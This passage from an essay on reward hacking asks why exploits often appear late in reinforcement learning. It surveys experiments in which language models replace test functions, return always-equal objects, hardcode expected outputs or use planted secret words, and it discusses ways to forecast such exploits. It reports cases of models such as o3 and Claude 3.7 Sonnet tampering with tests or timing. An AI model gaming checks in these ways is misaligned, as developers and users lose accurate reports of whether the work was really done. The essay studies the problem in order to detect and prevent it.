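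The successful hack came late compared with the first attempts, but the models had not learned a substantial part of the intended behaviour by then. Even after training without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 15.2 percent of the LeetCode test problems and Llama 6.8 percent. Hacking also left the models worse at the task, and when Wu and Tang removed the hacking models' access to the tests, they solved only 1.2 and 1.9 percent of the problems.

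### The same loophole in a more capable model

A benchmark published in December 2025, which Wu and Tang describe as concurrent work, has nearly the same loophole, but the order was different. Before training, its model, Qwen3-4B, hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of rollouts. The prompt named the function that would run the tests but didn't say that the model could replace it. In every run without a countermeasure, hacked rollouts outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps.

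As training went on, many rollouts here both solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests. A model that sometimes solves a problem loses nothing by also replacing the tests, and it gains whenever its solution is wrong. In some runs, these correct solutions later became rarer, while rollouts that replaced the tests without solving the problem increased. After training, the model hacked 79 percent of test problems, and in another 14 percent it gave a correct answer but still replaced the tests.

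The model had some of the intended skill before it started replacing the tests, but replacing them did not require being able to solve the problem.

### Late exploits that take no skill

The company Prime Intellect removed the question of difficulty altogether by planting an exploit that consisted of using a single word. In the experiments described in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote short texts and received the reward

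(1 − w) × visible + w × hidden.

The visible part measured how well the text met the stated requirements. The hidden part was 1 if the text contained a secret word and 0 otherwise, and *w* set its weight. The prompt never mentioned this word.

In one series of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest with no further requirements. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps.

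| Secret word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The model could write "Tuesday" as easily as "whisper", but it took over a hundred steps to do so regularly because the word almost never occurs in stories about forests. This supports the idea that starting odds affect when an exploit appears. But the wait grew more slowly than the rarity. "Copper" was five times rarer than "midnight" but took only two and a half times as long. Prime Intellect describes the growth as exponential. If so, a rarer word mainly needs a few more doublings to become common.

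The exact order of the rarest words means little. Their frequencies correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so chance could easily have changed their order.

Another series varied how hard it was to earn the visible reward. The model wrote about the benefits of exercise under nine requirements, such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. The secret word was "silver".

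| How the visible reward worked | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Text had to meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

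The exploit spread fastest when the visible reward was out of reach and slowest when the model could improve at the task gradually. This agrees with the effect of easier problems on Phi-4-mini, but a task can also be too easy, because once a model earns the full visible reward, only the secret word can raise its score. Prime Intellect reports one figure for each setting and no spread between runs, so a difference of a few steps may be noise.

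The last two rows also show that skill can grow before an exploit takes over even when the exploit doesn't require it. The model learned to meet more of the requirements and came to use "silver" relatively late, although it could have written the word at any time. Improving at the task was another way to earn reward and competed with the exploit. A researcher who saw only the two curves might wrongly conclude that the model had needed the skill to use the exploit.

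Trying to forbid the exploit sometimes made it take over sooner. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which rules out the secret word "silver", the visible reward became harder to earn and the model started using the secret word anyway. When the model was instructed not to write about metals, the exploit took over at step 41 instead of step 64, possibly because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely.

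### Which exploits come late?

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied exploits that differed in how hard they were to perform. They trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks, with a larger language model as the judge. A second judge added a bonus whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature. They dated the onset of hacking to the point when the bonus had clearly pushed the proxy score, which included it, above the original score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

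On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words at step 116, for a fixed format at step 301, and for self-praise at step 478. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100 percent of trials with the words, 66 percent with the format and 95 percent with self-praise. The model exploited self-praise last even though it could produce it almost every time before training.

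Wang and colleagues link when hacking of each feature began to how often that feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common. Training that encouraged good answers would therefore have also promoted the words and held back self-praise. The evidence is thin, because only six of their eight combinations of task and feature produced hacking. Difficulty did seem to matter after onset, since the format spread more slowly than the other features.

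### Skill without the exploit

Some models become better at a task and never exploit an available flaw. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle that required combining given numbers into an expression equal to a target. The models submitted one program file with the puzzle and their solution and another with the test. They could pass by solving the puzzle, changing its numbers or rewriting the test. The proxy reward depended only on passing the submitted test, while the true reward checked the solution against the original puzzle.

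Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Six became better at the puzzle without learning to hack, and the other two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to match an expression it could compute. This hack used some of the arithmetic the puzzle was meant to teach.

They then took the models that had not hacked and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 answers by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. Around 1.2 percent of these answers, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After this training, all the models still hacked at a rate close to zero, but several learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked in over 96 percent of cases, but Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack.

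In some models, hacking became dominant once the true reward had stopped rising. Others had learned to solve the puzzles but then switched to hacking, which is fairly good evidence that the skill came before the exploit. But Qwen2.5-7B hacked by rewriting the test so that it always passed, which required no skill at the puzzle. A few examples of cheating had made this exploit more likely to occur, and reinforcement learning then amplified it.

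A further experiment supports this explanation. Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of imitated answers at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Three small models all began to hack later when the share was 5 percent than when it was 10 or 20 percent.

The research group EleutherAI had even more trouble getting models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest exploit only required inserting a certain comment into the code. One of the hardest required the submitted program to alter its inputs before the test used them to calculate the expected answers. Each problem description contained a hint that could in principle let a model work out the flaw.

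EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly with the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. These models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In an example run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. That measure overstated hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts at a solution that passed incomplete tests.

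This seems to conflict with the benchmark where Qwen3-4B learned to hack within about 100 steps. The results probably differ because every problem in that benchmark had the same loophole, so each success made the same trick more likely on the next problem. With 26 kinds of exploit, a model had to find many different tricks or learn a general habit of looking for them.

EleutherAI then trained two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to find exploits, each model found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent, although Qwen could find just as many.

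## Can a late exploit be foreseen from earlier in training?

Researchers often test a model partway through training before deciding whether to continue. If they find no exploit, they have evidence about the current policy but very little about the one that further training will produce. Several recent methods provide better evidence about the later policy, provided the researchers already know which exploit to look for.

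### What a clean test proves

Suppose researchers watch *n* games played by one fixed policy, which exploits a flaw with probability *p* in each game, independently of the others. The chance that they see no exploit at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

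p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, researchers who see no exploit in 300,000 games can be 95 percent confident that the policy exploits the flaw in fewer than 1 game in 100,000. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit for small medical trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no patient was harmed. By their formula, if none of seven patients loses hearing, the risk of hearing loss could still be as high as 35 percent.

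In hide-and-seek, an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of box surfing would have given little reassurance. At that rate, seekers would have surfed 2,700 times in the roughly 270 million games between ramp defence and box surfing, and the learning algorithm could have reinforced it each time. To lower the limit to 1 in 270 million, a tester would have needed 810 million games without box surfing, far more than were played in the whole experiment.

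The rate also changes as training continues. Prime Intellect found no level of rarity that kept its planted words from spreading. Even "Tuesday", the rarest, was in 47.7 percent of stories by step 100. Sixteen doublings would take a behaviour from 1 in 100,000 attempts to more than half. However, with 256 rollouts per step, a behaviour that rare would at first appear only about once every 390 steps, so it might never appear in a short run.

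More sophisticated statistics can warn of behaviour that a test is too small to reveal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to misbehave on each of a set of test queries, fits a straight line to the ten worst results on a suitable scale, and extends the line to the much larger number of queries expected after release. But this method doesn't account for further training, which produces late exploits.

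### Simulating the rest of training

*SimHack*, published in October 2026, describes a simulator that predicts when a known exploit will take over. The researchers recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the model could replace the function that ran the tests, as in Wu and Tang's experiments. In the other 20, it could pass by memorising the answers to examples in the problem description. The paper defines onset as hacking in at least half of the rollouts.

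The simulator contains no language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout solves the problem correctly, hacks, or does neither. For the test-replacement loophole, the researchers estimated the starting values by sampling the untrained model 1,024 times per problem. For each training step, the simulator then takes the scheduled problems, draws random outcomes for their rollouts, and updates the probabilities according to the rewards those outcomes would have earned. In simplified form, the update is

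S′ ∝ αS + β,

where S and S′ are the probabilities before and after the step. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds to them directly. Both depend on everything drawn in that step, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The program actually applies the update to the logarithms of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

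The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict when the exploit would begin in the larger model under eight training recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent, or about 11 steps for an onset at step 100. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator ordered the recipes perfectly.

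Surprisingly, the simulator predicted onset better than the median of five earlier runs of the same recipe, which predicted five further runs with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. Onset probably varies so much between repeats that five runs are too few for a reliable median. The simulator's average error makes it look slightly more accurate than it is, though, because both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Most likely, hacking never reached half of the rollouts there, in which case the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error was 12.9 percent.

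### What moved the onset

The researchers found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take substantially longer to reach onset. This may be compatible with Prime Intellect's finding that more common words generally spread sooner, because Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model and training method the same. In the simple model of box surfing, the wait also depended on how much extra reward the exploit earned. If one model hacks twice as often as another at the start but gains only a quarter as much from each hack, it will take twice as long to reach onset. A model that can already solve many of the problems might be in this position.

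Even with the same starting model, the training recipe made a large difference to when hacking began. Onset tended to come earlier with 32 or 64 rollouts per problem than with 16. If a model hacks in 1 rollout in 1,000, the chance of at least one hack on a given problem is 1.6 percent with 16 rollouts and 6.2 percent with 64. Part of this effect arises because onset is measured in steps, and each step contains more attempts when there are more rollouts per problem. An earlier onset in steps therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model hacked after fewer rollouts in total.

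Ordering the problems from easy to hard, a common practice, also made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with hacks. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that successful hacking came sooner when fewer correct solutions could contribute to each update.

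The researchers then designed other orderings by hand and used the simulator to select four promising ones. In real training, hacking took over 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before then. The standard orderings included easy-first, which made them easier to beat. The exploit also remains available after the delay, so the benefit depends on stopping training in time.

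Ranking failures by how often they occur early in training can mislead researchers about which will matter later, as the memorisation loophole shows. At first, most rollouts that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Obvious memorisation was much rarer. In one case, the model returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Yet memorisation eventually dominated training.

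### Can the model explain the exploit before it uses it?

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs in what a model could explain. They measured an ability they call PRIME, which has three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and identifying how an incorrect solution could pass.

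In their main experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on programming problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known flaws, and the true reward came from a complete set. One exploit was to return an object that Python treats as equal to anything. At intervals during training, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked it about each part of PRIME. Two other language models scored its answers.

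| What became common | Approximate step |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 |
| Predicting what the proxy accepts | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 103 |
| Sustained hacking, in at least 25 percent of rollouts | 164 |

The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100, then fell to 12 percent as hacking spread. Here too, the model improved at the intended task before an exploit took over.

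A combined score for all three abilities gave some warning. It passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began, although Beigi and colleagues chose that threshold to describe the curve and had not fixed it in advance. Stronger evidence comes from models that were hacking in under 5 percent of rollouts. Twenty steps later, those whose scores had been low were hacking in 5 percent of rollouts, and those whose scores had been high were hacking in 37 percent.

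The staged build-up came before frequent hacking, but not before the first hacks. In one example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already returning the always-equal object at step 40 and reasoning as if this were a correct solution. Not until step 140 did they find it acknowledging that the solution didn't do the task. Its ability to explain the exploit may therefore have grown partly out of using it. The questions also contained strong hints. For the one about exploits, the model only had to judge whether a finished solution could pass a limited test while failing the task, which is much easier than inventing such a solution.

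A further experiment shows that a low hacking rate can be misleading. Beigi and colleagues switched to the true reward at about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40 percent of rollouts. After 80 steps, hacking had fallen to 3 percent, but the combined score had hardly changed. When they restored the flawed proxy, hacking climbed back to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

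### Estimating exploits while they are still rare

EleutherAI tried to measure an exploit's probability before it became common enough to count. The researchers used importance sampling, which makes a rare event happen more often and then corrects for having done so. They started the model's reasoning with a few words likely to lead to an exploit, let it continue, and checked whether it exploited the flaw. The estimate is the average of

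E × p(y)/q(y),

where E is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the model itself would begin with the words *y*, and q(y) is the probability that the source of those words would produce them. Suppose the source produces a phrase once in 10 attempts and the model would do so once in a million. An exploit that follows the phrase then counts as 1/100,000 of an exploit.

The opening words came from a copy of the model that the researchers had trained on exploits. They tested the method on GPT-OSS 20B while training it to imitate 14 kinds of coding exploit, and measured how often it used 10 other kinds. At most of the early checkpoints, they also sampled the model 64 times per problem to measure this directly.

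| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 1 billion | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 44 | 1.2 percent | 6.6 percent |
| 100 | 110 percent | 44 percent |

The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, so they would have been falsely reassuring. A later estimate was above 100 percent, which is impossible for a real rate but can happen when a few samples carry very large weights.

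The early estimates failed mainly because the researchers assumed the model would reason about an exploit before using it. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5 percent of successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". These exploits looked like accidents, and opening words about exploiting the test could not lead to them. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7 percent lacked such words. In Beigi and colleagues' example, the model also used the exploit first and described it as one later.

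Four kinds of exploit first appeared in direct sampling at checkpoint 25. EleutherAI observes that the late exploits were generally more complicated, though the pattern was not clear-cut. One required code that watched the test program as it ran and read the expected answers from its memory. Another required only a checking function that always returned "true", which is hardly more difficult than some of the early exploits.

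The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the exploits that would later exceed a 10 percent rate from those that would not. But this was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other material, and only two from the model trained on exploits. EleutherAI also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the trend would predict which exploits a model discovers through trial and error.

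### Exploits that nobody has listed

Researchers tested all three methods on exploits they already knew about. The simulator needs a rule that labels each rollout as a hack or not, and it learns from earlier runs with the same loophole. Beigi and colleagues describe the flaws they tested as a controlled set that may not capture the variety of real reward hacking. EleutherAI warns that a model can find exploits that nobody is monitoring for.

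Some evidence suggests that warning signs carry over from one exploit to another. Beigi and colleagues also looked for PRIME in the model's internal activations, and their measure worked fairly well on a kind of exploit they had left out when constructing it. EleutherAI's model learned from one set of exploits and then used others. But these were all ways to fool a program that checks code, and the researchers knew to look for them.

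Nobody had listed box surfing as a possible exploit before it appeared. Baker and colleagues would have needed a rule for recognising a surfing seeker to simulate its spread, and would have had to steer seekers towards a box beside a locked ramp to estimate its probability by importance sampling. Nobody would have thought of doing either without already suspecting the exploit.

Starting some test games from unusual positions would take less foresight. If researchers had placed seekers at random heights, including on top of boxes, and briefly trained copies of them from there, surfing might have appeared even if nobody had imagined it. This would work best for exploits like surfing, where much of the difficulty may be reaching the right situation. It would help less with an exploit that also needs a long sequence of unusual actions from that point.

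## Do late exploits refute the claim that exploits are easier?

If the claim is that every exploit takes less skill than the intended solution, one exploit that took more refutes it. Testing the claim under the other meanings of "easier" (better starting odds, closeness to the current policy, and less effort for the same reward) takes more than one case.

### Less skill and better starting odds

If box surfing was an exploit, it is the best counterexample to the claim that exploits always take less skill than the intended behavior. The designers expected seekers to climb ramps into shelters. To surf, a seeker had to climb a ramp and also grip a box from on top and steer it.

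A defender of the claim could reply that the hiders were locking the ramps away by then, so the seekers could no longer climb straight into a shelter. If no intended solution was left, surfing can't have been harder than the intended solution. That may be right, but it would mean the seekers surfed because nothing else worked, rather than because surfing took less skill, which was the original explanation.

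Few researchers claim that exploits are always easier. Lehman and colleagues wrote that loopholes are "often" simpler. Geirhos and colleagues did write "always", but they meant easy for a particular network to learn, which may have little to do with skill. A claim about what often happens can be true despite many exceptions. Anecdotes can't confirm it either, because people repeat them for being surprising. To test it, researchers would have to choose a set of training runs in advance, record every exploit, and note when each became common and how well the agent could do the task by then.

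Nobody appears to have published such a count. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) may come closest. The researchers looked for reward hacking in 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each combination. If every algorithm ran in every environment, that is about 20 episodes per training run, too few to date an exploit with any precision. Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes. The researchers counted any other episode as hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it, a method they acknowledge is circular.

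One of the detectors would also tend to miss early exploits. It measures a baseline correlation between the proxy and true rewards in the initial phase of training, then raises an alarm if the correlation drops. If an agent exploited a flaw from the beginning, the baseline would already include the exploit, so a count based on this detector would make exploits seem to appear later than they do.

The claim about starting odds also fails as a general rule, since an untrained seeker was very unlikely to surf. But experiments give it some support as a partial explanation of timing. When Prime Intellect changed only the secret word that earned extra reward, more common words generally spread sooner. Among words that already appeared in more than about 1 percent of stories, each doubling of the starting frequency made the word spread three to five training steps sooner. The relationship is much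 weaker across different models and training methods, and *SimHack* found that the initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict when hacking would take over.

### How to measure what is near

Late exploits are consistent with the claim that agents learn whatever improvement is nearest to their current policy. The set of nearby behaviours changes as the policy changes, so an exploit can enter that set at any point in training.

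But the claim is empty if the only evidence that an exploit was near is that the agent learned it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes appeals to simplicity on similar grounds. Some people expect training to produce schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, because a schemer's goals can be very simple. The essay argues that "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood" if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions.

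Nearness needs a measure that researchers can apply before the agent has learned the behaviour. The simple model of box surfing suggests one. For a given learning rate, the wait in that model depends only on how often the current policy produces a behaviour, *p*, and how much extra reward the behaviour earns, *G*. The larger their product, the shorter the wait:

nearness = G × p.

Researchers could save a copy of the policy partway through training and use it to estimate *p* and *G* for each behaviour being compared. They would estimate *p* by sampling from the copy, and *G* by forcing it to perform the behaviour. The claim predicts that the behaviour with the largest product of *p* and *G* will spread first. If behaviours with smaller products regularly spread sooner, the claim is wrong.

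Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent stumbles on an honest improvement worth 0.02 points in 1 game in 100, and on an exploit worth 0.5 points in 1 game in 10,000. Multiplying chance by value gives 0.0002 for the honest improvement and 0.00005 for the exploit, so the honest improvement is four times nearer. After much more training, the agent has used up the large honest improvements. The next one still turns up in 1 game in 100 but is worth only 0.002 points, so its product is 0.00002. The exploit is now two and a half times nearer, although its rarity and value have not changed and the agent has needed no new skill to find it.

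Simpler measures are incomplete. Starting frequency alone ignores the reward. The ability to produce a behaviour on request is a poor substitute for frequency, because Wang and colleagues' model could readily praise itself on request and still exploited self-praise last. Understanding the flaw isn't enough either, since a model may understand an exploit well and hardly ever use it. Beigi and colleagues' test of understanding gave some warning of hacking, but they found that training models to follow instructions seemed to raise their scores, while the models' safety behaviour partly held back the hacking itself.

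Even a very capable model can have a low *p* because it has not come across the exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a deliberately planted way to cheat. Models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered it. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, though this may be partly because some runs were more prone to cheating throughout. Only the models' memory changed between games, so the delay probably came from having to search for the exploit rather than from a lack of skill.

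The proposed measure has two drawbacks. Researchers can apply it only to behaviours they have thought of, which excludes the most surprising exploits. It also treats behaviours as separate, whereas learning one can make another much more common, as learning to use ramps did for surfing. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the measurements throughout training, and each set would predict only the next stretch of training.

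### Less effort for the same reward

If an exploit earns the same reward as the intended solution with less effort, a skilled agent may have reason to switch to it. How the two rewards compare depends on how well the agent does the task without the exploit.

Suppose success earns *R* points and honest attempts succeed with probability *s*, while the exploit always succeeds. If honest work costs *h* points in effort and the exploit costs *e*, the exploit pays when R − e > sR − h, or

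e − h < (1 − s)R.

If success earns 1 point, an agent that succeeds in 20 percent of honest attempts gains from the exploit as long as the penalty for its extra effort is below 0.8 points. For an agent that succeeds in 99 percent, the penalty must be below 0.01 points. A weak agent can therefore prefer a laborious exploit because it earns more. Saving effort decides the matter only for an agent that is already very good at the task, and only if the reward penalizes effort. Hide-and-seek had no penalty for energy use, and surfing took longer than using a free ramp, so saving effort does not explain the surfing.

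A case from software shows how easily people can mistake higher reward for less effort. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature, but the researchers kept back hidden tests that combined features. They describe an agent that writes code only to pass the visible tests as taking "the path of least resistance".

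On one task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. It produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that used a 2,900-line table to recognise the visible test programs and return stored answers. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

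The exploit came after a partly working honest solution and was shorter. But the software that managed the run kept the exploit because it scored higher, 97 against 53, and length was not a factor. A genuine compiler that passed every visible test would have scored higher than the table. The run also searched through versions of a program without training the model between them, so it is only an analogy for late exploits in training.

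### Are there simply more ways to cheat?

The number of unintended solutions could also explain late exploits. Designers usually have one kind of solution in mind, but there may be many other ways to earn the same reward. A longer and more capable search would then find more of them, whether or not they are easy.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* describes the general form of this argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made an early argument of this kind by comparing exploits to software bugs. Just as a more complex program is more likely to contain bugs, a viable hack becomes more likely as an agent and its available strategies become more complex.

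The argument is most convincing when it takes skill into account. An agent that has mastered five actions can combine them into 5⁴ = 625 different sequences of four, while one that has mastered ten can perform 10⁴ = 10,000. Suppose 1 in 5,000 sequences exploits some flaw. The less skilled agent probably has no exploit available, since the expected number is 0.125, while the more skilled agent can expect two. Exploits are still the same share of the possible sequences and have not become easier. If the argument is right, we should therefore expect some exploits to appear late in training, and many of these to depend on recently learned skills.

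Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, develop a related idea mathematically. They assume that each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality that matters to the designers, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes one tool's output correctly to the next. With *T* tools, the number of qualities is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2,

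where α is the share of pairs that interact. If a fifth of them do, 10 tools give at least 19 qualities and 100 tools give at least 1,090. Designers who check one quality per tool would cover at most 53 percent of them in the first case and 9 percent in the second. Wang and Huang prove that an agent with limited resources will put less effort into unchecked qualities than the designers would want.

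However, neglecting a quality differs from exploiting a flaw, and the proof doesn't count exploits or predict when they appear. It also assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Each check may cover more than this implies, because one test of the whole system can check many interactions at once.

There is some evidence that larger tasks leave more room for unmeasured failure. Zhao and colleagues compared the share of visible tests each program passed with the share of hidden tests it passed. The 90th percentile of the gap between them grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. They think this happens because connections within a program multiply faster than tests of single features. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and the gap combines all kinds of failure.

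The argument is weak because nobody has counted the ways to earn reward, and it is not clear what to count. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning the attic but not the bedroom or kitchen. It can clean any combination of the three rooms, which gives eight policies. Four of these earn the full reward, but three of those four leave the bedroom, the kitchen or both dirty. Each additional unrewarded room would double the number of policies that earn the full reward, and only one of them would clean the whole house.

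Counting pairs of policies makes the same robot look almost safe instead of very likely to go wrong. The eight policies form 28 pairs, and the proxy and true rewards rank only one pair (the attic alone against the bedroom and kitchen) in opposite orders.

A good count would still not give a probability, because training does not pick behaviours at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* illustrates this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong, so by counting alone we should expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new sums. Yet such networks do learn to solve new sums. The comparison with exploits is imperfect, because an exploit often gets more reward than honest work, so training favours it, while a network that memorises scores no better in training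 than one that has learned to add.

Skalse and colleagues recognised the same problem with rewards. They write that counting the policies a proxy ranks wrongly would require assumptions about how likely training is to encounter each policy. They doubt, for instance, that an agent learning to wash dishes would happen to solve climate change. These probabilities depend on what the current policy tends to do, so including them brings back ease in the sense of nearness. Counting policies could explain why there are so many exploits to find, but we would still need nearness to explain which of them an agent learns, and when.

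### Does competence make exploits worse?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent becomes more trustworthy when developers fix the exploits that appear early and then train it for longer.

One view is that agents become capable of new exploits as they grow more skilled, so training them longer doesn't solve the problem. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post from 2025, argues that exploits used to be accidents and were "either simple or took a long time for the model to learn". Language models now often reason about how they will be evaluated and cheat on purpose. For example, models that were supposed to beat a strong chess program sometimes replaced it with a dummy version. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model's program copied the answer from a reference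 solution, and a later version tampered with the timing. The post argues that many of these exploits would have been too difficult for any model before 2024.

Dharna and colleagues similarly write that modern models' abilities can "supercharge" old failures. Experiments with small models suggest the same. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents in simple grid worlds kept exploiting their rewards when the researchers used larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, or improved how the algorithm assigned credit.

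The opposing view is that skill can remove the motive to exploit. An agent that can reliably earn the reward honestly gains little by cheating, as the formula for effort shows. Wu and Tang found that exploits took over sooner when they limited how much a model could learn from honest solutions, and OpenAI's Minecraft agent was less likely to fall for a glitch if it had first learned basic crafting. Zhao and colleagues found that models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, although even the strongest models had a gap.

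That last result is weaker support than it seems, because deliberate exploits were rare and most of the gap came from poor work. In one database program, each feature worked alone but failed when a query combined it with others. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Stronger models may have smaller gaps mainly because they write better software, so the smaller gaps are little evidence about whether they cheat less when they can.

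Comparisons between models have a similar problem on the other side of the dispute. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, gives exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. But reinforcement learning can make a model both more capable and more inclined to pursue a score, and we can't tell from two models which change caused the increase. *EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such rates.

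Optimists can also argue that late exploits are repairable. As the 2025 post acknowledges, AI companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of reward hacking, because it makes their models less useful. Because a late exploit appears after the agent has learned most of the skill, developers who saved earlier copies can repair the flaw and resume training from a skilled copy that had not yet learned the exploit. OpenAI could have done this with box surfing by removing the force on agents that were off the ground.

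Repairs don't always help, though. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. They conclude that better tests help an agent that can already do the work but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the work is too hard. More searching didn't reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often became worse.

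The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of exploit. Some exploits replace honest work, such as overwriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. The better the agent is at passing the tests, the less it gains from overwriting them. Other exploits, like Prime Intellect's secret words, earn a bonus on top of honest work, and that bonus doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more skilled.

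Competition and open-ended goals can also keep honest reward scarce, however skilled the agent becomes. Seekers lost much of the benefit of their skill with ramps when hiders learned to lock the ramps away. In another case from the 2025 post, Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make a training program run as fast as possible. Claude made it seven times faster, then tried further changes that made the program fail some of its tests. It wrote the expected values into the program so that the tests would pass. The goal had no set endpoint, so Claude still had something to gain from cheating after it had done much of the job well.
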